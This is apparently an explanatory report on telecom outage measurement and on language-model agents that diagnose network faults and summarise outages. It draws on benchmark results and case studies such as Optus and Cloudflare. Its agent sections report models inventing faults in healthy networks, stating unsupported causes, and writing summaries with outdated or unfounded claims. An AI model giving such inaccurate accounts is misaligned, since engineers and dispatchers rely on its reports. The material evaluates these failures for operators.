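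Even if the whole fall is real, forecasting may not have caused it. Elisa also automated its configuration changes and software updates, and now uses a digital model of the network to check how a change would affect customers before making it. Those checks could prevent outages like the one at Optus without forecasting anything from telemetry. Google Cloud (2025) also describes Elisa's newer AI agents as handling prediction, diagnosis and action together.

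Nokia says that Elisa's virtual operations centre "predicts and prevents 96 percent of all incidents", but this figure probably includes many minor events that customers would never have noticed. If the centre prevented 96% of customer-impacted incidents, Elisa would have had 25 times as many without it. The 73% fall in these incidents, however, means that Elisa originally had only 3.7 times as many. Both figures could apply to customer-impacted incidents only if the number of potential incidents had grown nearly sevenfold. Elisa also has a commercial interest in these figures, since it sells its automation software to other operators.

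Elisa could measure what forecasting contributes by turning it on in a randomly chosen half of its regions and keeping everything else the same, including the automated repairs and the checks on changes. People who did not know which regions had forecasts would count incidents under a fixed definition for at least a year, to cover every season. If the regions without forecasts had 100 incidents and the regions with them had 60, forecasting would have prevented about 40% of incidents.

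Elisa's incident reports could also be compared with its competitors'. Finnish operators must report significant incidents to the regulator, Traficom, which grades them by the service, area and number of users affected, according to its *Significant performance incidents in communications networks and services*. Comparing reports from the same years would help separate Elisa's own progress from the effects of mild weather and of better equipment available to every operator. However, the comparison would test Elisa's whole automation programme and could not isolate the effect of forecasting.

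## Language models that diagnose faults and summarise network state

After a detector or forecast flags a problem, engineers still have to find out what is broken. Operators are starting to hand part of this work to language models, programs that learn to read and write by training on large amounts of text. A language model can take in a complaint in ordinary words, look up readings from equipment from several manufacturers, and explain the result to non-engineers, but it can also write a convincing explanation of a fault that does not exist.

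### How an agent investigates a fault

An agent is a language model that can run tools. The software around the model, known as a harness, passes its commands to the network and returns the results. An investigation usually goes like this:

1. The agent reads a ticket or an alarm, along with a description of how the network fits together.
2. It picks a possible explanation and runs a command to test it, such as sending a test message to a device or requesting a router's list of routes.
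3. It reads the result, revises the explanation and runs another command. This repeats until the agent settles on a cause or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
4. It writes a diagnosis that covers whether there is a fault, which device has it, what caused it and how to repair it. The same model may then write a status summary for other people.

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent diagnosed why a computer could not reach its gateway, the router that connects it to other networks. The agent looked up the computer's address and routes, then tried to contact the gateway and failed. It found that the netmask, the setting that defines which addresses are on the computer's local network, covered four addresses instead of about 16.8 million. The gateway's address was outside those four, so the computer could not reach it. The agent reported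 the netmask error and proposed the correct repair.

An agent can make an error at any step. Its first explanation affects which commands it runs, and it can misread a result or stop too early. The diagnosis may not mention the checks the agent skipped. Text that outsiders write in tickets, or that ends up in logs, can also mislead a model, by accident or on purpose.

### Faults reported in healthy networks

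Most tests of these agents include a real fault in every scenario, so they can't show how an agent handles a mistaken complaint. FaulT-Bench, which researchers at the University of Sydney published in August 2026, includes both real faults and mistaken complaints. Its 200 scenarios use eight small virtual networks of 4 to 32 devices that run real routing software. The researchers wrote a ticket for each scenario.

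They tested three agents, three times on each scenario. Claude Code, a general agent from Anthropic, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SADE, a research agent, used the same model but added troubleshooting playbooks. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and commands, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The table gives each agent's average score. A correct diagnosis earns 0.7 points, and a good explanation earns up to 0.3 more.

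| Ticket | Scenarios | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a real fault accurately | 80 | 0.93 |
| Names the wrong device for a real fault | 24 | 0.96 |
| Gives the wrong cause for a real fault | 24 | 0.91 |
| Reports a fault in a healthy network | 72 | 0.82 |

Misleading tickets did little harm when there was a real fault, because the fault left symptoms that the agents could find, such as a stopped program or a missing route. Healthy networks were harder for the agents, and SADE falsely reported a fault in 24% of the runs in which it gave an answer, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%.

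The agents usually disproved the complaint, but then kept looking until they found some harmless feature of the network and reported it as the cause. SADE's playbooks helped it locate real faults, but Tseng and colleagues suggest that the playbooks also gave it more ways to find something to report.

SADE had the most false positives but also the highest reasoning-quality score on healthy networks, 0.93 out of 1. That score partly measures whether the agent's claims match what it observed. An engineer who checks only that each observation in a diagnosis is real could therefore approve a diagnosis of a fault that does not exist.

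An agent with SADE's error rate can still be useful for sorting alarms. Suppose it investigates 100 alarms, of which 28 are real, which is the best-case rate from Swisscom's first trial. It would report a fault for about 17 of the 72 false alarms and clear the other 55. If it also diagnosed all 28 real faults, 62% of its reports would be correct, compared with 28% of the original alarms. But engineers would receive 17 written explanations of faults that don't exist, and these may be harder to dismiss than a bare alarm. The agent's actual rates on alarms could also differ, because alarms are worded differently from customers' tickets.

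### How the wording of a ticket changes the diagnosis

Tseng and colleagues rewrote each of the 72 mistaken tickets in five ways and left the networks healthy. In one scenario, the original ticket reports that a gateway keeps dropping out, gives its address and names a particular router as the suspected cause. One rewrite is in the voice of an excited customer who is certain that the router's port is failing. The vaguest reports that "the gateway thing" keeps stopping and gives no addresses or device names.

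| Wording of the mistaken ticket | Average score | Answers that report a fault | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 0.82 | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 0.82 | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, apologetic, no cause given | 0.68 | 31% | 11% |
| The apologetic ticket in a demanding tone | 0.71 | 28% | 13% |
| The certain ticket with the certainty removed | 0.64 | 35% | 19% |
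| The same, without addresses or device names | 0.50 | 47% | 22% |

The apologetic ticket lowered the score by 14.5 percentage points compared with the technical one, and the vaguest ticket lowered it by 32. Tickets that were confidently wrong lowered the score less than vague ones. An agent can test and reject the claim that a particular port is failing, but a vague complaint contains no specific claim to test.

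Claude Code was the best of the three agents on the technical tickets and the worst on the vaguest ones. On the vaguest tickets, 49% of its runs reached the step limit without an answer, and 74% of the answers it gave reported a fault, so only about 13% of its runs correctly concluded that nothing was wrong, compared with about 61% for SADE and 51% for ReAct. An operator choosing an agent should test it on tickets like the ones its own customers and staff write.

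Vague tickets also cost more. Claude Code ran about 30 commands per answer on the vaguest tickets, compared with 13 on accurate reports of real faults. Across the study, 9% of runs produced no answer but accounted for 23% of the cost.

Operators could reduce the problem by adding details before the agent starts. Customers can't be expected to know a router's name, but the operator's records can often link their account to the equipment that serves it.

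Making agents quicker to conclude that nothing is wrong would be riskier. The researchers reworded only mistaken tickets, so their results do not show whether vague wording also leads agents to miss real faults. The five customers who told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero were right, but customers in that position are unlikely to know which device has failed. An agent that readily dismissed vague complaints might have dismissed theirs.

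The tickets in FaulT-Bench are also tidier than real ones because the researchers wrote them rather than collecting them from a help desk. Another language model graded the answers, which may have introduced some errors.

### Diagnosis of real telecom faults

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 126 diagnosis tasks based on real telecom maintenance cases with the sensitive details removed. When an agent runs a command, it receives output that the researchers recorded from equipment by makers including Huawei, Cisco and H3C. A correct answer must name every faulty device, the part affected and the cause, and nothing else.

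| Agent and model | Fully correct | Expert checks that it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| HermesAgent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| HermesAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 41.1% |
| Human experts | 81.0% | Not reported |

The tasks are difficult. Five experts divided them up, spent 40 to 60 minutes on each task, and got about one in five wrong.

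These scores are much lower than those in FaulT-Bench, although the models are newer. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.94 on accurately reported faults in FaulT-Bench, but with Sonnet 5.5 it fully solved only 35% of the CTBench tasks. CTBench gives no partial credit in this measure and blocks some useful commands, and 60 of its 126 tasks have more than one cause. A buyer who sees a high score for a diagnostic agent should ask how many faults each case contained and whether the agent had full access to the network.

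Yan and colleagues examined why Codex failed on 66 tasks:

| Main error | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one of several causes | 28 |
| Reported the wrong kind of fault | 23 |
| Named the wrong device or part | 13 |
| Added a cause that was not there | 1 |
| Gave no usable answer | 1 |

In one task, two faults blocked a user's traffic. A firewall had no rule to let the user through, and a router's list of permitted addresses did not include the user's address. Codex reported the firewall fault but missed the router fault. An engineer who acted on that diagnosis would fix the firewall, but the user would still have no service.

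In another task, Codex named the right firewall but reported a routing error, when the real fault was that a backup mechanism was off. On a similar task, HermesAgent identified the missing backup mechanism but attributed the fault to a neighbouring switch, which could send a repair team to the wrong equipment.

Even simple faults were hard to diagnose fully when there were several. Codex usually recognised the type of fault when someone had switched off an interface, but it fully solved only 7% of the tasks that involved one. These tasks contained about two such interfaces each, so Codex probably often found one and missed another.

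Codex also did badly without the decisive evidence. It solved 7 of the 19 tasks in which the most direct command was unavailable or failed, and 14 when the researchers made the evidence available. Claude Code solved 14 with or without it. Outages can remove this kind of evidence, as Telstra's did in July 2026.

The share of expert checks is harder to interpret. For each task, the experts listed the commands an investigator should run, and the share counts only those exact commands on the right devices. Codex skipped at least one listed command in 47 of its 60 fully correct answers.

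The researchers removed alternative commands that would have given an agent the same evidence. But an agent may need fewer checks than the experts listed, and a skilled engineer might also skip some, so the score does not prove that the 47 answers were lucky guesses. Engineers who want the full evidence would still usually have to run some of the checks themselves.

All but one of the CTBench researchers work at Huawei, which sells network equipment. None of the agents they tested is a Huawei product, so there is no obvious reason for the results to favour one of them. However, the choice of cases and the experts' preferred checks may reflect the company's equipment and methods. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the tests used recorded outputs, which cannot change as a live network does.

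Agents came closer to matching the experts when they only had to trace the path traffic takes through the network. Codex got 88% of these 108 tasks fully right, compared with 96% for the experts. An agent could therefore help engineers work out which equipment serves an affected area, even if they make the diagnosis themselves.

Accuracy depends on the harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) as well as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro traced 15% of the paths correctly in Claude Code and 27% in Codex or HermesAgent. Operators should test the complete product they plan to use, because a score for the same model in another product may not apply.

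### Causes that the evidence does not support

A manager who pastes an outage ticket into a chatbot and asks what went wrong gives the model a description of the symptoms but no way to investigate. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *CloudIR-Bench*, using 950 real incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, then asked eight models to predict the cause and the repair from a title and a short summary.

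The researchers checked 375 of the predicted causes by hand, covering three of the models. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and 7 of those were precise. Most of the other 92 correct predictions matched the real cause in general terms but left out details. The 276 wrong predictions included 84 with invented facts and 73 with faulty reasoning.

An engineer given the same short summary as the models would probably not have known the cause either, so the low accuracy is not a fair measure of how well these models diagnose faults when they have telemetry. It is more worrying that the models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases, or about 4%.

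For five and a half hours in July 2022, for example, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. When predicting the cause, one model restated the symptom, a failure in the file upload function, and guessed that it was probably due to a backend service, a programming interface or a database.

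That prediction still scored well on automatic measures, which compare its wording with the correct answer. Both texts mention users and file uploads and follow the pattern "this happened because of that". Tran and colleagues warn that such scores can be high even when the cause is wrong. A vendor that reports only how similar its summaries are to engineers' reports has not shown that the summaries are correct.

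In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the reasoning goes wrong. They ran six models 48,000 times on alerts from two cloud test systems, with one fault in each case. Each model listed its three most likely explanations. The best model included the right fault in the right place in up to 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one. Random guessing would have achieved about 6% and 0.4%.

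The researchers defined 16 types of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 transcripts. It found about five per transcript. Four types had the strongest link with wrong answers:

- settling on one explanation early and neglecting the others;
- repeating steps without making progress;
- choosing evidence arbitrarily;
- keeping an explanation after later results had contradicted it.

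The share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when one of these reasoning failures was present. Difficult cases may cause both bad reasoning and wrong answers, so the reasoning failure may not explain the whole difference. Engineers can still use the list to look for specific problems in an agent's record of its work.

Other failures included inventing alarms, getting the order of events wrong, and naming the component that reported a symptom as its source. In a telecom network, a model could easily make the last mistake by identifying router P2 as faulty because it raised an alarm about its failed neighbour, P1.

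Letting the models investigate step by step did not reliably improve their answers, and the smaller models often did worse. More data did not always help either. Accuracy usually improved when Riddell and colleagues removed alerts about calls between services, because these were numerous and drew attention away from more useful signs. Removing performance measurements or logs made the results worse. An operator should therefore test which data its model can use before connecting every source.

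Both studies cover cloud services, and the second includes only single faults, so their exact rates may not apply to telecom networks. But CTBench found similar problems in telecom networks, including stopping at the first plausible cause and mistaking where a symptom appears for its source.

### How far newer models change the results

Most of the models in these tests are out of date. Newer versions have replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 (tested in FaulT-Bench), GPT-5.5 (CTBench), and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 (CloudIR-Bench). Riddell and colleagues tested still older models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, because operators can run them on their own computers and keep network data private. Some operators may therefore keep using such models after stronger ones appear. The most recent model in the four studies is Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, and none of the studies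 includes the strongest models available in December 2026.

Newer models will probably solve more of the CTBench tasks, but it is less clear that they will stop reporting faults in healthy networks. Tseng and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were no better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. An operator can test this fairly cheaply, since one full pass of FaulT-Bench's 200 scenarios with all three agents cost about US$165. Until someone publishes such results, the kinds of error found in these studies are a better guide to newer models than the exact error rates.

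### Errors in status summaries

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a wrong status summary. Five errors matter most for outages. The examples are invented.

| Error | Records | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cause | Engineers have not found the cause. | "A power failure caused the outage." |
| Omitted area | Two towns have no service. | "The outage affects Northtown." |
| Old data given as current | 5,000 customers were offline at 9:00. | "5,000 customers are offline" (sent at 11:00). |
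| Correlation stated as cause | Calls began to fail after an upgrade. | "The upgrade made calls fail." |
| Lost uncertainty | Engineers suspect fibre damage. | "The fibre is damaged." |

Most of these errors also occur outside telecoms. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error in summaries of financial texts, including made-up causes, confused times, unsupported conclusions and missing qualifiers. All ten concern the claims that a summary makes, not facts it leaves out. A person or program that checks only the summary's sentences will miss a town that it never mentions.

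Summaries written by language models may omit facts more often than they invent them. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) describes an initial study of 80 summaries of software bug reports, in which about 48% had missing information and about 12% included fabricated content. These rates may not apply to outage summaries, because a bug report describes one problem in one program, while an outage can spread and change by the minute. Reviewers should still check outage summaries for missing information as well as invented facts.

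Language models make some errors even when copying facts from a finished report. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on extracting details from reports by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The table shows the range of exact matches across the six models for Amazon's reports, which averaged only 151 words.

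| Detail | Without examples | With examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 48–83% | 96–99% |
| Start time | 85–95% | 91–96% |
| End time | 66–87% | 86–89% |

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt corrected most of the errors in location. Some of those errors may have been harmless, because the test required an exact match and a model could have used a different name for the same region. End times remained the hardest, and every model got at least 11% of them wrong. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and newer ones may copy more accurately. But a summary written during an outage draws on records that are still changing, and the end time is usually only an estimate.

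Researchers have only recently begun testing summaries written from incident logs. *SLS-Bench* (2026) uses artificial logs modelled on real incidents. Its reference summaries describe only effects that are visible in the logs, and must express uncertainty where the evidence is inconclusive. In one scenario, a customer dashboard fails while the API behind it keeps working, and after a partial recovery some checks succeed and others fail. A summary that reported either a total outage or a full recovery would be wrong.

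This is a good standard for telecom summaries too. Phone calls can work while data does not, and service can return in one town before another. A model that has to produce one short, confident sentence is likely to leave out these distinctions.

### A worked example

In this invented outage, the operator has the following records at 14:30:

- **13:05** Engineers start a software update on router R4.
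- **13:12** R4 loses its link to another router, and mobile sites begin to go off air.
- **13:20** There are 41 sites off air, 29 in Northtown and 12 in Eastvale.
- **14:10** There are 17 sites off air, 5 in Northtown and 12 in Eastvale.
- **14:15** Ten emergency test calls from Northtown all connect.
- **14:20** An engineer notes that the update may have triggered the failure, but that fibre damage is also possible.

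A language model writes this summary:

> A router software update caused a mobile outage in Northtown at 13:12. Forty-one sites are off air. Emergency calls are not affected. Service will return by 16:00.

The four sentences contain six claims, and each needs its own check.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The update caused the outage. | Unsupported | The timing fits, but the engineer has not ruled out fibre damage. |
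| The outage is in Northtown. | Supported, but incomplete | Eastvale is missing, and all 12 of its affected sites are still off air. |
| It began at 13:12. | Supported | This matches the time when the link failed and sites began to go off air. |
| There are 41 sites off air. | Out of date | This was true at 13:20. The latest count is 17. |
| Emergency calls are not affected. | Unsupported | Nobody has made test calls from Eastvale, and ten successful calls cannot rule out a partial failure in Northtown. |
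| Service will return by 16:00. | Unsupported | The records contain no estimate of the repair time. |

Only the start time is both correct and complete. The outdated figure, 41, is easy to miss because it appears in the records. A reviewer, or a second model checking the first, has to check the number and also compare the time of the record with the time of the summary.

The model based its claim about emergency calls across the whole outage on ten test calls in one town, all of which connected. Checking this claim matters most in Eastvale, where none of the affected sites has recovered.

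A summary that keeps to the records could read:

> Seventeen mobile sites were off air at 14:10 (12 in Eastvale and 5 in Northtown), down from 41 at 13:20. The outage began at 13:12, shortly after a router software update started, but engineers have not confirmed the cause. Ten emergency test calls from Northtown connected at 14:15, and nobody has yet tested calls from Eastvale. There is no estimate of when service will return.

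This version is longer and less reassuring, but it would show a dispatcher that nobody has checked whether people in Eastvale can reach emergency services.

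## How the size and cause of an outage are misjudged

Reports of an outage usually combine three claims: that a service is down, how many people the outage affects, and why the service failed. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a report can be right about one and wrong about the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Service is down | Failed attempts to use it, confirmed by more than one kind of measurement | A measurement changes while the service keeps working |
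| How many people it affects | Customer and call records, including attempts that never reached the core network | Someone counts only the records that are easy to find |
| Why it failed | A fault that explains the symptoms and, ideally, recovery once engineers remove it | Someone picks an event that happened at the same time |

The network operator usually has the best access to evidence of an outage's size and cause, but may not have found it yet or may not want to publish it. Journalists, regulators and other operators therefore often rely on measurements from outside the network.

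### Four ways to measure an outage from outside

Outsiders can collect the routing messages that networks exchange through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If every route to a block of addresses disappears, people elsewhere can no longer reach it. But most losses of connectivity leave no trace in these messages. *Advancing the Art of Internet Edge Outage Detection* (Richter, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2018) reports 1.5 million disruptions in a year of logs from a large content delivery network, a company that delivers websites from servers close to users. About 80% of the disruptions did not show up in public routing data.

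Deliberate shutdowns can be just as hard to see. When Iran cut off most internet access in February 2026, traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level, but Iranian networks announced about as many ordinary (IPv4) addresses as before. Cloudflare concludes in *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) that the authorities were filtering traffic. The company delivers and protects websites, and its Radar site publishes data on the worldwide traffic the company sees.

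Routing data can also suggest the wrong kind of problem. When a route disappears, routers try one backup path after another before withdrawing the route, and they announce each path they try. During an Optus outage in November 2023, announcements for one block of addresses outnumbered withdrawals by about ten to one. A Twitter user took the spike in announcements for something sinister, according to *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

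**Active probing** sends short test messages to many addresses and treats a missing reply as a sign of an outage. It works even when nobody is using the connection, but it cannot detect outages behind firewalls, and some network operators block the messages or complain about them, as *Durbin* (2024) points out.

Richter and colleagues checked outages reported by a probing system called Trinocular against a content delivery network's logs. They could confirm only 27% of the outages lasting at least an hour. In 60% of them, the addresses reported as down had kept requesting web content as usual. Many of the false outages came from a few blocks of addresses that seemed to fail repeatedly. Excluding blocks with five or more outages in three months raised the confirmed share to 74%, but it also removed real outages. The share of complete block outages in the logs that Trinocular detected fell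 from 94% to 74%. The data are from 2017 and Trinocular's developers already knew about the problem, so today's rates may be better.

A fall in traffic is closer to what customers experience, but it doesn't always mean an outage. At least 10% of the disruptions that Richter and colleagues found were not outages. The operator had moved customers to other addresses, so the old addresses stopped sending traffic while the customers stayed online. Many other disruptions coincided with scheduled maintenance.

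Cloudflare Radar's detector forecasts an hour of traffic from the six periods in the past four weeks that most resemble the last 24 hours. It flags traffic that stays far below the forecast for the whole hour, or falls even further below it in the latest 15 minutes. Cloudflare describes this as basic statistics, not a trained model. The company would rather miss some outages than publish false ones, although it gives no error rates. Staff look for confirmation in other data and mark each alert as verified or as a false positive. The detector ignores places with too little traffic to forecast, and it can miss shallow drops.

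A serious outage can cause only a small drop in web traffic. On 14 January 2026, a software fault disrupted voice and data for Verizon customers across the United States, and New York warned residents that emergency calls might fail, according to Fortune (2026). Cloudflare saw only a "minor drop" in Verizon's mobile traffic. Ordinary phone calls do not appear in web traffic, so Cloudflare's data would not have shown how many calls were failing.

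Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, compares the number of reports about a service with the average for that time of day over the past year, counting only one report per person for each company. These reports can reveal a fault that the operator's own monitoring has missed, but people do not always know whose network has failed.

On the day of the Verizon outage, Downdetector received more than 163,000 reports about Verizon, around 1,400 about T-Mobile and over 1,300 about AT&T, according to Reuters (2026). Fierce Network's *RESOLVED* (2026) at first reported, citing Downdetector, that the outage was also affecting AT&T. AT&T and T-Mobile replied that their networks were working normally and that their customers might have trouble reaching people on Verizon. A customer whose call to a Verizon phone fails may well report an outage at their own operator.

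T-Mobile would look unusually troubled that day if compared only with its own past, but it had less than 1% as many reports as Verizon, which points to a single fault at Verizon. Most people who lose service never file a report, so the 163,000 reports don't show how many customers lost service.

Combining sources reduces these errors. IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), a public system now run at Georgia Tech, uses routing data, active probing and "background radiation", the stray traffic that infected or misconfigured devices send to unused addresses. CAIDA's *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)* describes how the system combines these sources before it raises an alert. According to an IODA user guide, the system shows complete network outages but not the blocking of single apps or the deliberate slowing of connections.

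### Why a drop in traffic does not reveal its cause

A power cut in Tanzania on 27 June 2026 sharply reduced the country's internet traffic for at least five hours. In October 2025, the government had shut down the internet around an election. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) calls the data from the two events "nearly identical".

The depth of the drop does not help much either. The examples below come from Cloudflare, Ohlsen and APNIC. The explanation of what caused the Optus outage comes from the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report.

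| Network | What outsiders saw | Cause | Where the cause came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, January 2026 | Traffic near zero | Government shutdown | The regulator's order to mobile operators |
| VI Powernet, US Virgin Islands, March 2026 | Traffic near zero | Power cut | A post by the power company |
| Karib Cable, Saint Lucia, June 2026 | Traffic near zero | Cable break | Reports of a cut fibre near the island |
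| Optus, Australia, November 2023 | A large block of addresses vanished from routing tables | A routing change that exceeded limits set on Optus's routers | Optus's evidence to the Senate |

In each case, outside data could show that something was wrong, but the explanation came from people who knew about an order, a power station, a cable or a router setting. A machine-learning model given only traffic data would have the same problem, because its input would not distinguish the causes.

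The timing of an outage sometimes helps identify its cause. Sudan had ten shutdowns in April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours at the same time of day, during national exams. Cable damage would not follow that schedule. In the Republic of Congo, traffic fell 82% below the expected level in January 2026, and the operator Congo Telecom said a damaged undersea cable was the cause. In March, traffic there fell almost to zero for about 60 hours, starting on the day of a presidential election, and the government gave no explanation. Similar shutdowns at the 2016 and 2021 elections make it likely that this was another, but that pattern is weaker evidence than an operator naming a cable.

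Official statements are not always reliable. On 5 January, Ugandan authorities denied that they would shut down the internet, but the regulator ordered the shutdown eight days later. IODA's team therefore compares its data with findings from journalists, digital rights activists and other measurement groups, according to APNIC's *IODA* (2024).

A faulty change can increase traffic. In May 2026, an error at the registry for Germany's .de addresses made many German websites unreachable. Requests to look up .de addresses rose because computers kept retrying failed lookups. A detector set to flag only falling traffic would have missed the outage.

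Outside data can also exaggerate the area affected. VI Powernet's traffic almost stopped in March 2026, but traffic from the island of St Croix fell by only about 40% because other providers kept working.

### Optus and the 229 failed emergency calls

Optus's mobile, internet and fixed-line services failed nationwide at 4:05am on 8 November 2023, affecting an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. The outage was obvious, but it took much longer to establish its cause and the number of failed emergency calls, which was at first miscounted. The Senate committee's account does not mention AI as a cause of the outage or the miscount.

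Optus told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed. It did not correct this figure until 23 January 2024, eleven weeks after the outage, when it raised the count to at least 2,697, nearly twelve times as many. Both figures came from Optus. Telstra could confirm only that it had answered every call that reached it. As in 2025, this did not show how many calls had failed on the way.

The reason for the failed calls also took months to emerge. Optus's 4G and 5G masts had shut themselves down, which should have made phones search for another operator's network. But some 3G masts stayed on air even though they could no longer carry calls, and phones near them did not search for another network. Optus gave this explanation to a government review in January 2024, and the review's expert advice supported it.

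Accounts of the main fault changed several times in the first ten days. Optus first described a "technical network fault", while some commentators suspected a cyberattack. By 10:20am the company was fairly confident that there had been no attack, but the Department of Home Affairs could not completely rule one out that day. On 13 November Optus pointed to routing changes that followed a software upgrade on an international network owned by its parent company, Singtel. Three days later Singtel said the upgrade was not the root cause.

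Optus then distinguished the trigger from the routers' response to it. The trigger was the upgrade, which had sent traffic and routing information along a different path. The new information exceeded a preset limit on about 90 of Optus's routers, which all disconnected themselves. Cisco, which made the routers, confirmed that they had worked as configured. Engineers had to restart around 100 devices at 14 sites.

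That evidence is much stronger than the early statements because it explains why every backup failed at once. It also shows why a summary limited to one cause can mislead. For example, "A software upgrade caused the outage" mentions a real event but leaves out the router limits, which Optus could have changed.

### Cloudflare and the suspected attack

On 18 November 2025, many websites that use Cloudflare began to show error pages. According to the company's own report (Cloudflare, 2025), staff suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic.

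Cloudflare staff suspected an attack partly because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it runs on separate equipment, so some staff thought an attacker might be targeting both. Staff in the internal chat also worried that the outage was another in a recent series of large attacks.

The status page failure was a coincidence, and the temporary recoveries happened because a database change had reached only part of a cluster. At 11:05 UTC, engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which made a query return duplicate rows and doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines. The cluster produced a new file every five minutes. The file was bad if it came from a part of the cluster that had the change and good otherwise, so the network alternately failed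 and recovered. Once the whole cluster had the change, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

AI was involved in the outage but did not cause it. The file listed the features, or traits of web requests, that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The software that loads the file allowed at most 200 features and crashed when the file contained more. On machines with an older version, the software did not crash, but the model scored every request zero. Customers who had set rules to block bots would have blocked many real people.

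ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from many outside locations, saw error codes that indicated failing servers rather than lost connections. This ruled out a cut cable but not an attack, since a flood of requests can also make servers fail. The decisive evidence came when engineers restored an earlier version of the file and service recovered. By 13:37, about two hours after the investigation began, they were confident that the file was the trigger, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

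### A route leak before the US operation in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Helton (2026), in the security newsletter *Radar #16*, noticed that Cloudflare Radar had recorded a route leak in Venezuela about 14 hours before the first explosions. In a route leak, a network passes on routes it should not have, which can draw other people's traffic through it. CANTV, the state-owned internet provider, leaked routes to addresses belonging to one of its customers, Dayco Telecom.

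Helton had reason to look, because a US general had mentioned the military's cyber command when describing the operation, and someone who diverts traffic can collect intelligence from it. Helton acknowledged that routing anomalies are common and that much was unexplained, but found the timing "very interesting".

In *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, Cloudflare's reply, Herdes reports that CANTV had leaked routes eleven times since the beginning of December. It had also listed itself nine times in a row in the leaked path. That would have been a strange way to divert traffic, because routers prefer short paths. CANTV already carried traffic for Dayco, so it had little need to divert it. Herdes thinks loose rules about which routes CANTV passes on are the likely cause, but adds that nobody can be certain.

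The frequency of the leaks matters most. There were eleven in about five weeks, or roughly one every three days. If they were spread at random, about a quarter of days would have had at least one. Leaks often come in clusters, so the true share is probably lower, but a leak on the day before a military operation is still not much of a coincidence.

APNIC later found that the path Radar flagged as a leak lasted 30 seconds, as seen from one neighbouring network. Dayco's routes had disappeared for a few minutes and were coming back at 15:40 UTC, while routers were still trying out paths. A slightly different leak of the same routes existed before and after the flagged one, so the event was not new. APNIC describes other leaks on Radar that lasted a second or two and probably misdirected no traffic. Radar reports a leak if a single message contains an improper path, without checking how long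 the path lasts or how far it spreads.

None of these accounts attributes the leak or its detection to AI. The false lead came from a rule that treats every improper path alike and from a person who compared one leak with the news before comparing it with CANTV's other leaks. A language model given the same alert and headlines could easily make the same connection, because such models readily supply causes that the evidence does not support.

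### The outages of November 2026

Several large failures hit the United States from 12 to 17 November 2026. The table gives the causes stated by the organisations involved, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*, NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* and, for air traffic control, WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026).

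| Service | Dates | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–14 November | An old software defect, redirected traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Air traffic control network | 13 November | Two incompatible types of router, made worse by a recent cable upgrade |
| Workday (payroll and staff records) | 13–14 November | A disaster-recovery test that connected to live databases |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug in one of the bank's own hardware systems |
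| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |

Many people suspected that the outages had a common cause. Senator Josh Hawley said that if they were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to Financial Express' *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours*. The researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that this was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026).

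That calculation shows that the week was unusual, but not that the failures were connected. One of the roughly 690 weeks since August 2013 had to be the worst. Public attention also makes a cluster look larger. After several big services had failed, Protos' *LIVE* (2026) added an hour-long disruption of the National Weather Service website to what it called a "disturbing trend". Few people would have heard about that disruption in a quieter week.

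Some entries in the cluster were probably the same outage counted more than once. Downdetector showed a rise in complaints about other banks and the payment service Zelle on the day of the Chase failure. US Bank said its systems had not failed, and Zelle said it was not down. NDTV Profit suggests the customers who complained were trying to send money to or from Chase.

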